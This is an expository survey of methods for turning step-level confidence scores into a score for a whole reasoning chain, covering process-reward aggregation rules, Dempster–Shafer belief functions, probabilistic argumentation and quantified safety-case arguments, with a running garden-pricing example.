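How much a detour matters depends on the purpose of the score. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks where any failed step is disqualifying. If an agent deletes the wrong database and then restores it, an overseer may well want the chain to score low.

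### The last step

If each score estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, the last score is the natural choice because it is based on the whole chain. The earlier scores estimate the same chance with less information.

Multiplying such forecasts counts the same risk repeatedly. The running product in the method of Zhang, Shan and colleagues is a forecast of this kind. In the garden example, it is 0.95 after step 1, then 0.855, 0.684 and 0.65. Multiplying all four gives 0.36, because the risk at step 1 is counted four times, the risk at step 2 three times and the risk at step 3 twice.

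The minimum works in this case because a running product never rises, so its lowest value is also its last. Other forecasts can rise. Suppose a forecast is 0.5 after step 1, and step 2 raises it to 0.9 in half the runs and lowers it to 0.1 in the other half. If the forecasts are calibrated, the last score is correct in both cases, but the minimum gives 0.5 to runs that succeed 90% of the time.

The last-step rule fails when each score applies only to its own step. In the garden example, the 0.95 covers only the multiplication by the price of turf, not the pond. The software library scorio uses the last step by default, so users with this kind of scorer need to change the setting.

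### The average step

In the table, a step that is almost certainly wrong lowers the mean from 0.95 to 0.90, which is also the mean for the garden example. In a chain of n steps, changing one score from 0.95 to 0 lowers the mean by 0.95/n, so a fatal error affects the mean less as the chain gets longer.

If each confidence is the overall chance that a step is right, the mean is exactly the expected share of correct steps, regardless of how the steps depend on each other. This is useful for giving partial credit, but a solution with 95% correct steps can still have a wrong answer. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) ranked models by their average step score and found that the worst model's score was about 77% of the best model's. With a stricter method that penalizes the first error, the gap between best and worst was about 52%.

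People often use the mean to avoid rewarding length. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages step scores rather than adding them so that an agent earns nothing extra for taking more steps. *PRISM* (2026) also guards against fatal errors. Its score rises with the share of correct steps, but stays below 0.3 if the verifier judges the final answer wrong and is at least 0.5 if the verifier judges it right.

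The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, is a compromise between the mean and the product. A chain whose steps all score 0.95 gets 0.95 at any length. The chain with one step at 0.01 gets 0.76, which is well below its ordinary mean of 0.90 but still far too high for a chain that is almost certainly flawed.

Another option is to average only the weakest parts of a chain. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) scored segments of a chain by token probabilities. The average of the lowest-scoring 10% of segments and the confidence of the final portion both distinguished correct from incorrect chains better than the average of the whole chain. However, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that the performance of the lowest-10% score depends strongly on segment length, first getting worse and then improving as segments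 grew longer.

### Experiments that compare the rules

Most comparisons test which rule picks the most correct solutions from a set of candidates. They measure ranking and not calibration.

The early results differed. Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 solutions per problem and got 78.2% right using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the minimum, a difference of three problems. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) found that using the last step's score beat both. It attributes the difference to its training labels, which were the share of completions that succeeded rather than yes-or-no judgments.

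Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation with scorers trained on different labels. Each scorer chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table shows the average accuracy in percent over seven sets of problems.

| Training labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd data) | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
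| Completions filtered by a language model judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The first two rows fit the theory. Scoring by the last step is the best rule for the scorer with completion labels, which describe eventual success, and the worst for the scorer with human labels, which describe the steps themselves. But the labels matter more than the rule. The scorer with filtered labels does better under its worst rule than the other two do under their best, and neither of those two reaches the 66.2% of a simple majority vote.

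The pattern also has exceptions. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, a scorer from another group, was trained on completion labels but did better with the product (64.9%) than with the last step (63.1%). When a larger 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the three rules gave almost equal results for the scorer in the first row, at 69.3%, 69.5% and 69.4%.

A single set of problems can decide which rule has the higher average. With the RLHFlow scorer and the larger model's solutions, the product led the last step by 1.8 points on average across seven sets. On MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, the product scored 84.6% and the last step 71.7%. On the other six sets, the product averaged 66.7% and the last step 66.8%. The training labels are therefore a reasonable basis for a first choice of rule, but they don't replace testing it on the intended task.

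The rules often agree because the lowest score is often the last one. This was true of more than 40% of solutions for four of the scorers that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined. More recent comparisons also show small differences between rules. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared the last step's score with the product of the step scores on solutions from four models, and the average accuracies differed by at most one percentage point. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tried five rules on problems that combine images and text and found that its improvements largely held under all of them.

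Two scoring rules can be about equally accurate and still choose different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product of the step scores with their geometric mean, using a Qwen scorer and 32 candidates per problem. Each rule picked a correct answer for 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On 500 competition problems, the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369. But the rules chose different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the competition problems. This matters to an overseer who relies on the written reasoning, though usually not to one who needs only the answer.

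Zheng also tested the effect of deleting a step from a solution, rescoring the shortened version and adding it to the candidates. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product, which raises the score unless the remaining steps now score lower. Averaged over seven scorers and two sets of problems, adding the shortened version changed which solution was selected more often with the product than with the geometric mean (by 9.6 percentage points), the minimum (10.1) or the last step (12.7). With the Qwen scorer, the difference from the geometric mean was only about one or two points and may be due to chance. It was much larger for some of the other scorers, so using the product with them carries a real risk of selecting a solution because part of its argument is missing.

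## Belief functions, which separate ignorance from doubt

The rules so far treat a confidence of 0.80 in the pond estimate as a 0.20 chance of error, whether the number comes from a long record or from very little evidence. With little evidence, most of the 0.20 represents ignorance rather than a reason to doubt the step. Belief functions separate ignorance from doubt by giving each claim a lower and an upper degree of support.

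This approach is called Dempster–Shafer theory. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, showed how probabilities for one question lead to upper and lower probabilities for a related one, and gave a rule for combining sources of information. Glenn Shafer extended this work to everyday evidence in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. According to Shafer's *Constructive Probability*, the motive was that a body of evidence may be "too complicated or confusing to deal with holistically". People can then judge its parts separately and combine the judgments by formal rules. Reasoning chains are scored step by step for the same reason.

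### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. A mass function m divides one unit of belief among nonempty sets of these answers. The share given to a set, called its mass, supports the claim that the true answer is in that set, without favoring any member.

Denœux's *Theory of belief functions* gives the example of a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness saw the murderer in the dark and can say only that it was a man. The witness is drunk 20% of the time. The testimony therefore puts a mass of 0.8 on the set {Peter, John} and leaves 0.2 on the set of all three suspects. The 0.2 doesn't count against Mary, because a drunk witness provides no evidence about anyone.

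Belief and plausibility follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie inside A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief is the support that the evidence gives to A, and plausibility is 1 minus the support for the opposite. The claim that the murderer is a man has belief 0.8 and plausibility 1. For Peter alone, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1, since the testimony fits him but doesn't single him out. For Mary, they are 0 and 0.2. An ordinary probability distribution would have to divide the 0.8 between Peter and John, although the testimony doesn't justify any particular division.

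The simplest mass function puts p on one claim and leaves 1 − p on the full list of answers. Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün (2023) stress in *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* that 1 − p represents the uncertainty of the evidence, not support for the opposite claim. If the pond step's 0.80 has this meaning, the step has a belief of 0.80 and a plausibility of 1. If the 0.80 comes from a long record with one error in five, the other 0.20 is mass on "wrong", so belief and plausibility are both 0.80.

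Most records lie between these extremes. Subjective logic, a related calculus by Audun Jøsang, describes them with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For a yes-or-no claim with r observations in favor and s against, the usual formulas are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

| Record of similar steps | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
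|---|---|---|---|
| 80 right, 20 wrong | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 right, 1 wrong | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| No record | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two records have the same success rate, but the second has much higher uncertainty. Subjective logic also includes a base rate, which is the probability to assume when there is no evidence. Multiplying the base rate by the uncertainty and adding the belief gives an ordinary probability. With a base rate of 0.5, this probability is 0.79 for the long record and 0.71 for the short one.

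### Combining the four steps

Suppose each step in the garden example has its own piece of evidence, which works like a witness. The witness for the pond step is reliable with probability 0.80. If the witness is reliable, the step is right; otherwise, the step may be right or wrong.

When the four witnesses are independent, the chance that all are reliable is again the product, 0.65. This is the belief that all four steps are right, and therefore that the price is right. In the remaining 35% of cases, at least one witness is unreliable, but no evidence points to an error, so the plausibility stays at 1.

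This calculation is much older than the theory. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, traces it to the clergyman George Hooper, who published rules for testimony in 1699. If one witness reports what another witness said, and their chances of being reliable are p₁ and p₂, Hooper's degree of belief in the event is p₁p₂, so adding another witness to the chain cannot strengthen the support.

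Evidence may also count against a step. If the evidence about different steps is independent, the belief that every step is right is the product of the masses in favor of each step, and its plausibility is the product of (1 − mass against) for each step. If the pond estimate has a mass of 0.80 in favor, 0.05 against and 0.15 uncommitted, the chain has a belief of 0.65 and a plausibility of 0.95. If all the mass not in favor of a step counts against it, both products are 0.65, the ordinary result.

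A chain with a wrong step may still end in the right answer, so the final answer needs separate treatment. *Using Dempster-Shafer Theory in Knowledge Representation* (Saffiotti, 2013) gives an example that infers a conclusion from a premise and a rule. The premise has 0.6 support for it and 0.3 against it, while the rule has 0.8 for it and none against it. The conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 support for it and none against it, because the 0.3 counts only against the premise.

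Belief functions still require knowledge of dependence. Multiplying beliefs requires independent evidence rather than independent steps, but the scores for one chain usually come from a single scorer whose blind spots affect several steps. If we don't know how the four witnesses depend on each other, the belief that all the steps are right can be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80, the same limits that apply to ordinary probabilities.

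### Evidence against the conclusion

Suppose a landscaper looks at the garden and gives a rough estimate that doesn't fit the model's price. The overseer treats this as independent evidence, with a mass of 0.3 on "the price is wrong" and 0.7 uncommitted. Dempster's rule combines this evidence with the support from the steps. It multiplies every mass in one source by every mass in the other and assigns each product to the answers that both sources allow.

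| | Landscaper supports "wrong": 0.30 | Landscaper leaves it open: 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps support "right": 0.65** | Contradiction: 0.195 | Right: 0.455 |
| **Steps leave it open: 0.35** | Wrong: 0.105 | Open: 0.245 |

The price can't be both right and wrong, so the two sources can't both be reliable. The rule discards the 0.195 and divides the other three products by what remains, 1 − 0.195 = 0.805. This gives a mass of about 0.57 for "right", 0.13 for "wrong" and 0.30 for "open". The belief that the price is right falls from 0.65 to 0.57, and its plausibility falls from 1 to 0.87.

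In general, for sources with mass functions m₁ and m₂, the rule is

m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs whose overlap is C] / (1 − K)

where K is the total mass of the pairs with no overlap.

These two numbers can help an overseer decide what to do next. If a chain has a belief of 0.65 and a plausibility of 1, it lacks evidence, so another check may resolve the uncertainty. If both are 0.65, there is already substantial evidence of a risk, and repeating the work may be a better use of time than collecting more of the same evidence.

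### Sources that conflict or overlap

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, gave the best-known example of Dempster's rule going wrong. One doctor gives a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumor. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis that both allow, and the product of its two masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradiction and rescales the remainder to 1, so the tumor becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

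One reply is that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor ruled out the other's main diagnosis completely, so if both are right, only the tumor is left. Ordinary probability gives the same answer if the three diagnoses start out equally likely and the reports are independent. Shafer's book includes a remedy called discounting, which moves part of each source's mass to the full list of answers to allow for mistakes. If each doctor is 90% reliable, meningitis and concussion end up with about 0.47 each, the tumor with 0.01, and 0.05 remains uncommitted. This result is sensible, but the overseer must allow for unreliability beforehand to get it.

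Other replies change the rule. Ronald Yager's version treats the contradictory mass as ignorance instead of discarding it, which gives a belief of 0.455 and a plausibility of 0.895 in the garden example. Pinto Prieto and colleagues let the treatment of conflict depend on the purpose. For example, a self-driving car should stop at the slightest evidence of danger, even if other evidence contradicts it, but a system that only warns a human driver may need to wait until the evidence agrees, because constant alarms are distracting. They also prove that computing beliefs in their model is #P-complete in general, so it is impractical to calculate them exactly for large bodies of evidence.

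Another problem is that Dempster's rule counts overlapping evidence more than once. The rule gives the same result as Hooper's second rule, for independent witnesses who report the same event, which is a belief of 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If two scorers each support the pond step with a mass of 0.80, the combined belief is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. But if the second scorer is the same model with a slightly different prompt, it may add almost no new evidence, in which case the combined belief should stay close to 0.80. Shafer warns in his book that the rule requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence".

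Thierry Denœux published a cautious rule for combining overlapping evidence in 2008. It builds on a measure from Shafer's book, in which a mass of p for a claim has a weight of −log(1 − p). Dempster's rule adds the weights of two sources that support the same claim, whereas the cautious rule keeps only the larger one. Two scorers with masses of 0.80 and 0.60 therefore give 0.80 under the cautious rule and 0.92 under Dempster's. The drawback of the cautious rule is that the second scorer adds nothing even if it is independent.

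The cautious rule doesn't account for dependence between steps. The four witnesses in the garden example support four different claims, so there are no repeated weights to drop, and the rule gives 0.65 again even if all four scores come from the same flawed scorer.

### Support is not a forecast

A belief of 0.65 is the chance that the evidence proves the price right. The computer scientist Judea Pearl objected that this differs from the chance that the price is right. The price may still be correct when one of the witnesses is unreliable, and the theory doesn't specify how often that happens. Among many chains with a belief of 0.65 and a plausibility of 1, a success rate of either 65% or 95% would be consistent with the beliefs. An overseer therefore can't check beliefs for calibration as they can check forecasts.

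Supporters of belief functions disagree about what the numbers mean. Smets (2000) lists several models that share the name Dempster–Shafer theory and blames the shared name for much of the field's confusion. Shafer interprets a degree of belief by comparing the evidence to a witness with a known chance of being reliable. He rejects the view of beliefs as lower limits on an unknown probability, which he considers a separate theory. Klopotek (2017), in *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function*, objects that a computer's conclusions are of practical use only if the numbers correspond to something in the world. This objection is hard to avoid for a chain-level estimate, which is supposed to match how often chains succeed.

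Smets proposed turning beliefs into probabilities for decisions by dividing each uncommitted mass equally among the answers it covers. After the landscaper's estimate, "right" gets half of the uncommitted 0.30, for a probability of about 0.72. But this number depends on how the overseer lists the answers. If the list contains the right price and three wrong ones, "right" gets only a quarter of the uncommitted mass, and the probability is 0.64 with the same evidence. Records of how often similar chains succeeded would be a better basis for a forecast.

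### Safety arguments as a test case

Shafer recalls telling the psychologist Amos Tversky that belief functions and Bayesian probability were both ways of weighing evidence that might or might not give useful results, and that neither was a norm people had to follow. Engineers have tried using belief functions to judge how much confidence a safety case as a whole deserves, a problem that resembles scoring a reasoning chain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system such as an aircraft or a chemical plant is safe enough to operate. Its main claim rests on smaller claims.

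Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). Six use belief functions or close relatives, five use Bayesian networks and one uses weighted averages. They reproduced each method's published example where they could, then changed it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example didn't suit the test.

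One counterexample concerns a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification supports the claim that each of the first 20 has been eliminated, with masses of 0.8 for, 0.1 against and 0.1 uncommitted. A fault analysis and tests cover the last hazard. The method gave the main claim, that all the hazards are under control, a belief of 0.80. The reviewers then replaced the evidence on one hazard with strong evidence that it had not been eliminated, with masses of 0.05 for and 0.90 against. The belief in the main claim fell only to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable.

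This happens because the method averages over the hazards, so it has the same weakness as the mean step confidence. Multiplying would have exposed the failure, but it would also have given the original argument a very low belief, since 0.8 to the twentieth power is about 0.01.

The reviewers also merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the evidence, which left three hazards. They report that belief in the main claim dropped from 0.77 to 0.08 and that the argument became unacceptable. However, the 0.08 is the sum of the support for the three hazards divided by 21, the original number of hazards. Dividing by three gives 0.56, with 0.37 against and 0.07 uncommitted. The criticism still holds in a weaker form, because relabeling the hazards shouldn't change the belief by 0.21.

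Another method rates the trustworthiness of a hazard log, a record of known dangers, on criteria such as whether someone independent verified it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. A log could get top marks even if two engineers with documented records of incompetence had checked each other's work. A score for a reasoning step can have the same flaw if it counts whether a check was done but ignores the result.

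Only one of the twelve methods had been tested in an experiment. Its developers, Cyra and Górski, asked 31 master's students to assess arguments and compared their judgments with the method's results. The typical difference was 0.66 to 1.10 categories on the rating scale, depending on the type of argument. This was about as large as the difference between the students' own first and repeated assessments, which was 0.62 to 1.03 categories. But the developers had used the same data to set the method's parameters, and agreement between the method and the students doesn't show that either was right. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on any of the methods to approve a critical system without much stronger evidence, though they don't claim that the underlying theories are wrong.

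Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods calculate confidence for unsound arguments. In their approach, assessors first look for counterevidence and check that every claim is justified, and they calculate confidence only if the argument passes. Strong evidence that a hazard had not been eliminated would stop the process before any averaging. This is a good answer for safety cases, where experts examine each claim, but it helps less with a model's reasoning chain if the step scores are meant to avoid having an expert examine every step.

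Bloomfield and Rushby also reject belief functions for the reasoning in an argument, though they find them plausible for judging how well evidence supports a claim. They think such methods try to assess the logic, the counterevidence and the strength of the argument at once. They instead use ordinary probability, with different formulas depending on why a claim has several supporting claims. They no longer recommend multiplying confidences in general, because the result for the main claim is always very low. They still use the product for certain kinds of argument and as a warning sign.

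### Uses with language models

Two recent systems apply Dempster's rule to language models. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses it in debates, where several models answer the same question and revise their answers after reading each other's. Models in a minority often switch to the majority's answer even when their own is right. To counter this, the system compares each pair of models for similarity in their conclusions and reasoning, and uses subjective logic to turn the similarities into beliefs about which peers to consult. A trained program selects the peers, and Dempster's rule combines the selected models' beliefs. A second program uses the result to set how varied each model's next answer should be.

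The beliefs in this system concern which peers to consult, not whether an answer is correct, so its numbers shouldn't be read as chances of being right. With V models in the debate, initial uncertainty is V / (V + total similarity to peers), which is always above one half because no similarity exceeds 1. The sources also aren't distinct, because the models have read each other's answers and each similarity counts toward the beliefs of both models in the pair. The system may still work well as a whole, and Wu and colleagues report better accuracy than existing debate methods with less text.

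*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory inside models that process both images and text. The method takes the internal values, or features, that the model computes just before choosing a token, and treats each one as evidence for or against each possible output. It converts a weight of evidence e into a mass of 1 − exp(−e), which is the inverse of Shafer's weight formula. Dempster's rule then combines the masses into one score for conflict between the features and another for ignorance. The method requires no extra training or repeated sampling.

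The team tested the scores on four models and four kinds of failure. The conflict score improved AUROC for detecting failures by 10.4% relative to strong alternatives, and the ignorance score improved it by 7.5%. High conflict was associated with hallucinations, in which the text doesn't match the image, and high ignorance with failures on unfamiliar kinds of images. This is the best evidence so far that distinguishing conflict from ignorance is useful for overseeing models, because the two failures call for different responses. More information may help with an unfamiliar image, while a conflict requires finding out which evidence is wrong.

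Both systems combine evidence available at the same time, from several debaters or from many features. Using belief functions across the successive steps of a chain would require a scorer to report support for and against each step separately, but a process reward model normally gives a single number. Repeated completions could supply the missing information. In the first garden example, two of eight completions reached the right answer, which in subjective logic gives a belief of 0.2, a disbelief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.2. But these numbers are forecasts of eventual success, so they can't be multiplied across steps either.

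## Probabilistic argumentation, which weighs reasons for and against

The landscaper's estimate in the garden example doesn't fit in the list of four steps, because it counts against the result and isn't part of the calculation. A list also can't show a second way of reaching the same result. Suppose the model works out the lawn's area by subtracting the pond from the whole garden, then again by counting squares on the plan. Either calculation would be enough alone, but both depend on reading the plan's scale correctly, so they can fail together. A graph can show all of this, using nodes for claims or arguments and arrows for which ones count for or against others.

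Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard kind of argument graph in 1995. It treats each argument as a point with no internal structure and has only one relation, attack (Polberg and Hunter 2017, *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*). An argument stands if all its attackers fall, and it falls if any attacker stands. Suppose the landscaper's estimate attacks the model's price, and a reply that the landscaper forgot the pond attacks the estimate. Nothing attacks the reply, so the reply stands, the estimate falls and the price stands. If two arguments attack each other, either one could stand or both could stay undecided, and Dung defined several standards for such cases. Later versions, called bipolar graphs, add a second relation, support.

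Researchers have added numbers to such structures in at least three ways. The numbers mean different things in each, so a 0.7 from one method isn't comparable with a 0.7 from another.

### The chance of proving a claim

Haenni, Kohlas and Lehmann attach probabilities to assumptions, such as "the model read the scale correctly", and use logical rules to connect the assumptions to a claim. The claim's degree of support is the probability that the true assumptions are enough to prove it.

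Kohlas and Monney's *Probabilistic Assumption-Based Reasoning* (1993, online 2013) presents an early version of the method using the example of a burglar alarm. On any occasion, there is a 1% chance that something other than a burglar, such as an earthquake, could set off the alarm. If the alarm sounds and no such cause is present, there must be a burglar, so the support for a burglary is 0.99.

This support differs from the probability of a burglary. If burglars come on one night in 1,000 and other causes arise on one night in 100, only about 9% of alarms involve a burglar. The alarm also makes an earthquake much more likely, but the method leaves the earthquake's probability at 1%. Support can therefore be too high or too low when used as a forecast.

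In the garden example, suppose the model reads the scale correctly with probability 0.8 and the rest of each calculation is sound with probability 0.9, with all three events independent. The scale is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. Both calculations fail in 1% of those, or 8 cases. At least one calculation proves the area in the remaining 792, so the support is 0.792.

Each calculation alone has a support of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The formula for independent reasons would combine them into 1 − 0.28 × 0.28, or 0.92. This is too high because it assumes that the second calculation can succeed when a misread scale has ruined the first. Support can't exceed 0.8 however many calculations the model adds, because they all rely on the same reading of the scale.

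Adding the two probabilities doesn't work either, because it gives 1.44. *Use of Rapid Probabilistic Argumentation for Ranking on Large Complex Networks* (2008) notes that arguments must be disjoint before their probabilities can be added. Here the first calculation succeeds with probability 0.72, and the second succeeds where the first fails with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072. These cases don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added to get 0.792.

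Suppose there is also an independent reason to doubt the scale, with a probability of 0.3. Its effect depends on how it conflicts with the premise. For example, the plan may be out of date, in which case the model can read the scale correctly and still get the wrong dimensions. The premise is then useful only if the reading is correct and the plan is current, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The support falls to 0.56 × 0.99, or about 0.55.

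Alternatively, a second reader who is reliable 30% of the time may report a different scale. The plan has only one scale, so the two readers can't both be reliable. Kohlas and Monney discard such contradictory cases, as Dempster's rule does. These cases have a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which leaves 0.76. The cases that still prove the area have a probability of 0.792 × 0.7 = 0.554, so the support is 0.554 / 0.76, or about 0.73. An overseer who knows only that an objection has a score of 0.3 can't tell whether the support should be 0.55 or 0.73.

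This method's main advantage is that it represents dependence between lines of reasoning as a shared assumption, but it covers only the dependence that someone has thought to include. If one scorer rated every step, an overseer could add the assumption that the scorer understands plans, but would then need a probability for it.

The calculation can also become very large, since 30 assumptions have over a billion combinations. Kohlas and Monney reduce the work by finding only the smallest sets of assumptions that prove the claim. *SMProbLog* (Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) translates the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that, once built, computes the final sum efficiently. The system can also estimate unknown probabilities from observed cases, so an overseer with records of past chains would not have to guess them all.

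### Arguments that may not belong in the graph

Li, Oren and Norman, in *Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, instead give each argument and attack in a Dung graph a probability of belonging in the graph. Vesic and Doder (2024), in *Argumentation theory*, set out how to calculate the probability that a claim stands. The calculation lists every graph that could result, finds the probability of each by multiplying, which assumes independence, and adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which the claim stands.

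Suppose the model's price is certainly in the graph, the landscaper's objection is in it with probability 0.6, and the reply about the pond is in it with probability 0.5. This gives four possible graphs.

| Present besides the price | Probability | Does the price stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | Yes |
| Reply only | 0.20 | Yes |
| Objection only | 0.30 | No |
| Both | 0.30 | Yes |

The price stands with probability 0.70. An attack can have its own probability, conditional on both arguments being present. For example, the landscaper may have priced a different kind of turf. If the objection therefore has only a 0.5 probability of conflicting with the price, the price stands with probability 0.85.

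The number of possible graphs grows exponentially with the number of uncertain arguments and attacks. Li, Oren and Norman therefore estimate the probability that the claim stands by drawing graphs at random and counting how often it does. With 10,000 draws, the estimate is within about 0.01 of the exact value 95% of the time, whatever the size of the graph.

The result is the probability that the claim survives the known objections, which may be very different from the probability that it is true. If nobody has raised an objection, the price in this example survives with probability 1, even if the calculation behind it is poor. The method suits an overseer who is unsure which objections apply, as long as the quality of the original reasoning is measured separately.

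Polberg and Hunter call this the constellations approach and contrast it with an epistemic approach, in which the graph is fixed and each argument has a degree of belief. The epistemic approach restricts which beliefs can go together. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation* (Potyka, 2018) describes several possible restrictions. One limits the belief in a claim to at most 1 minus the belief in any attacker, and another requires that belief to be at least as high as the belief in any supporter.

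For example, if the four steps support the price with a belief of 0.65 and the landscaper's objection has a belief of 0.30, the belief in the price must lie between 0.65 and 0.70. If the objection rises to 0.50, the belief in the price would have to be at least 0.65 and at most 0.50, which is impossible, so the overseer can tell that the scores are inconsistent. Potyka proves that a computer can find such ranges efficiently when each restriction is a weighted sum of beliefs in single arguments. The problem becomes intractable in general if restrictions can also refer to two arguments being true together.

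Both approaches need a graph, but the text of a reasoning chain rarely shows which steps depend on which. Polberg and Hunter asked people to read dialogues in five stages, rate their agreement with each statement and say how the statements were related. Participants often saw relations other than the intended ones, and some knew that two statements were connected without being sure how. The experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that two people may draw different graphs for the same chain and so get different estimates from the same step confidences.

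### Base scores, attackers and supporters

Gradual scoring weighs arguments without requiring probabilities. Each argument starts with a base score from 0 to 1, and a formula raises or lowers that score according to the strength of the argument's supporters and attackers. The calculation starts with the outermost arguments and works inward to the claim.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of argumentation to language models. In its simplest form, the system asks a model for one argument for a claim and one against it, then asks how confident the model is in each argument. A deeper version adds one argument for and one against each of those arguments. The claim's strength starts at either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in the claim. The system answers "true" if the final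 strength is above 0.5.

The main experiments use a formula called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of all the supporters into one number, s:

s = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

It combines the attackers into a number a in the same way. With no supporters, s is 0, and with no attackers, a is 0. If b is the claim's base score, its final strength is

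b + (1 − b) × (s − a) if s is at least a

b − b × (a − s) if a is greater than s

One of the test claims is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that the works were controversial, scores 0.85. The attacking argument, that precise historical records aren't available, scores 0.70. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575. Freedman and colleagues report a strength of 0.75, which would require a base score of about 0.71.

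The result of 0.575 depends only on the difference between support and attack, so arguments with strengths of 0.15 and 0 would give the same result. The original pair represents a close contest between strong arguments, while 0.15 and 0 represent a nearly complete lack of evidence. Unlike belief functions, this formula doesn't distinguish the two situations. The result also doesn't mean that such claims are true 57.5% of the time.

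The formula can be interpreted as a probability when all the arguments are on one side. With only attackers, the strength is b × (1 − a), which is the chance that the claim's own basis holds and every attack fails, if these events are independent. When there are arguments on both sides, the formula subtracts one combined strength from the other, and that interpretation no longer applies.

Shared premises cause the same error as before. Freedman and colleagues restrict their graphs to trees, in which each argument has only one path to the claim, so a premise that two arguments share must appear twice or be hidden inside both. The two calculations of the lawn's area would again combine to 0.92 instead of 0.792.

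Another problem is that the formula treats supporters as separate reasons, any one of which may be enough, while the steps of a chain are usually all necessary. If the four steps in the garden example support the price and its base score is neutral, the price gets a strength above 0.999. If the pond estimate turns out to be certainly wrong and its score drops to 0, the strength is still above 0.999, whereas the product of the step scores would be 0. Even adding an attacker with a strength of 1 would only lower the price's strength to 0.50, because the remaining steps still support it.

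A better way to use the formula is to treat the whole chain as a single argument. Its base score could be the product of its step confidences, 0.65, with the landscaper's objection as an attacker at 0.3. The argument's strength is then 0.65 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.46. This approach uses multiplication to combine steps that must all be right and the graph to weigh separate reasons for and against the result.

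### Accuracy compared with direct questions

Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim tests common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several pieces of knowledge, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They compared their system with asking the model whether the claim was true, asking it for a confidence from 0 to 100, and having it reason step by step before answering. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven models in percent, with the system in its simple version, which has one argument on each side.

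| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| Stated confidence | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| Arguments, neutral base score | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 |
| Arguments, estimated base score | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning did best on all three sets, and arguments alone, with a neutral base score, did worst. When the base score was the model's own confidence in the claim, the argument system averaged 66.0% across the sets, compared with 65.7% for asking the model for its confidence directly. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the end-to-end judgment in the base score, with the arguments adding very little. Arguments didn't help the larger GPT-4o on MedClaim, where it scored 85% with a direct question and 83% with arguments and an estimated base score. All the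 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones might produce more informative arguments.

The stronger case for the system is that people can see and change what determines its answer. In one example, it wrongly rejected a claim because an argument against the claim had a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5, on the ground that the argument was fallacious, changed the answer to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the score of an argument against it never increases that strength. Written step-by-step reasoning has no such guarantee, since a correction may not affect the model's answer, or the answer may change for an unrelated reason.

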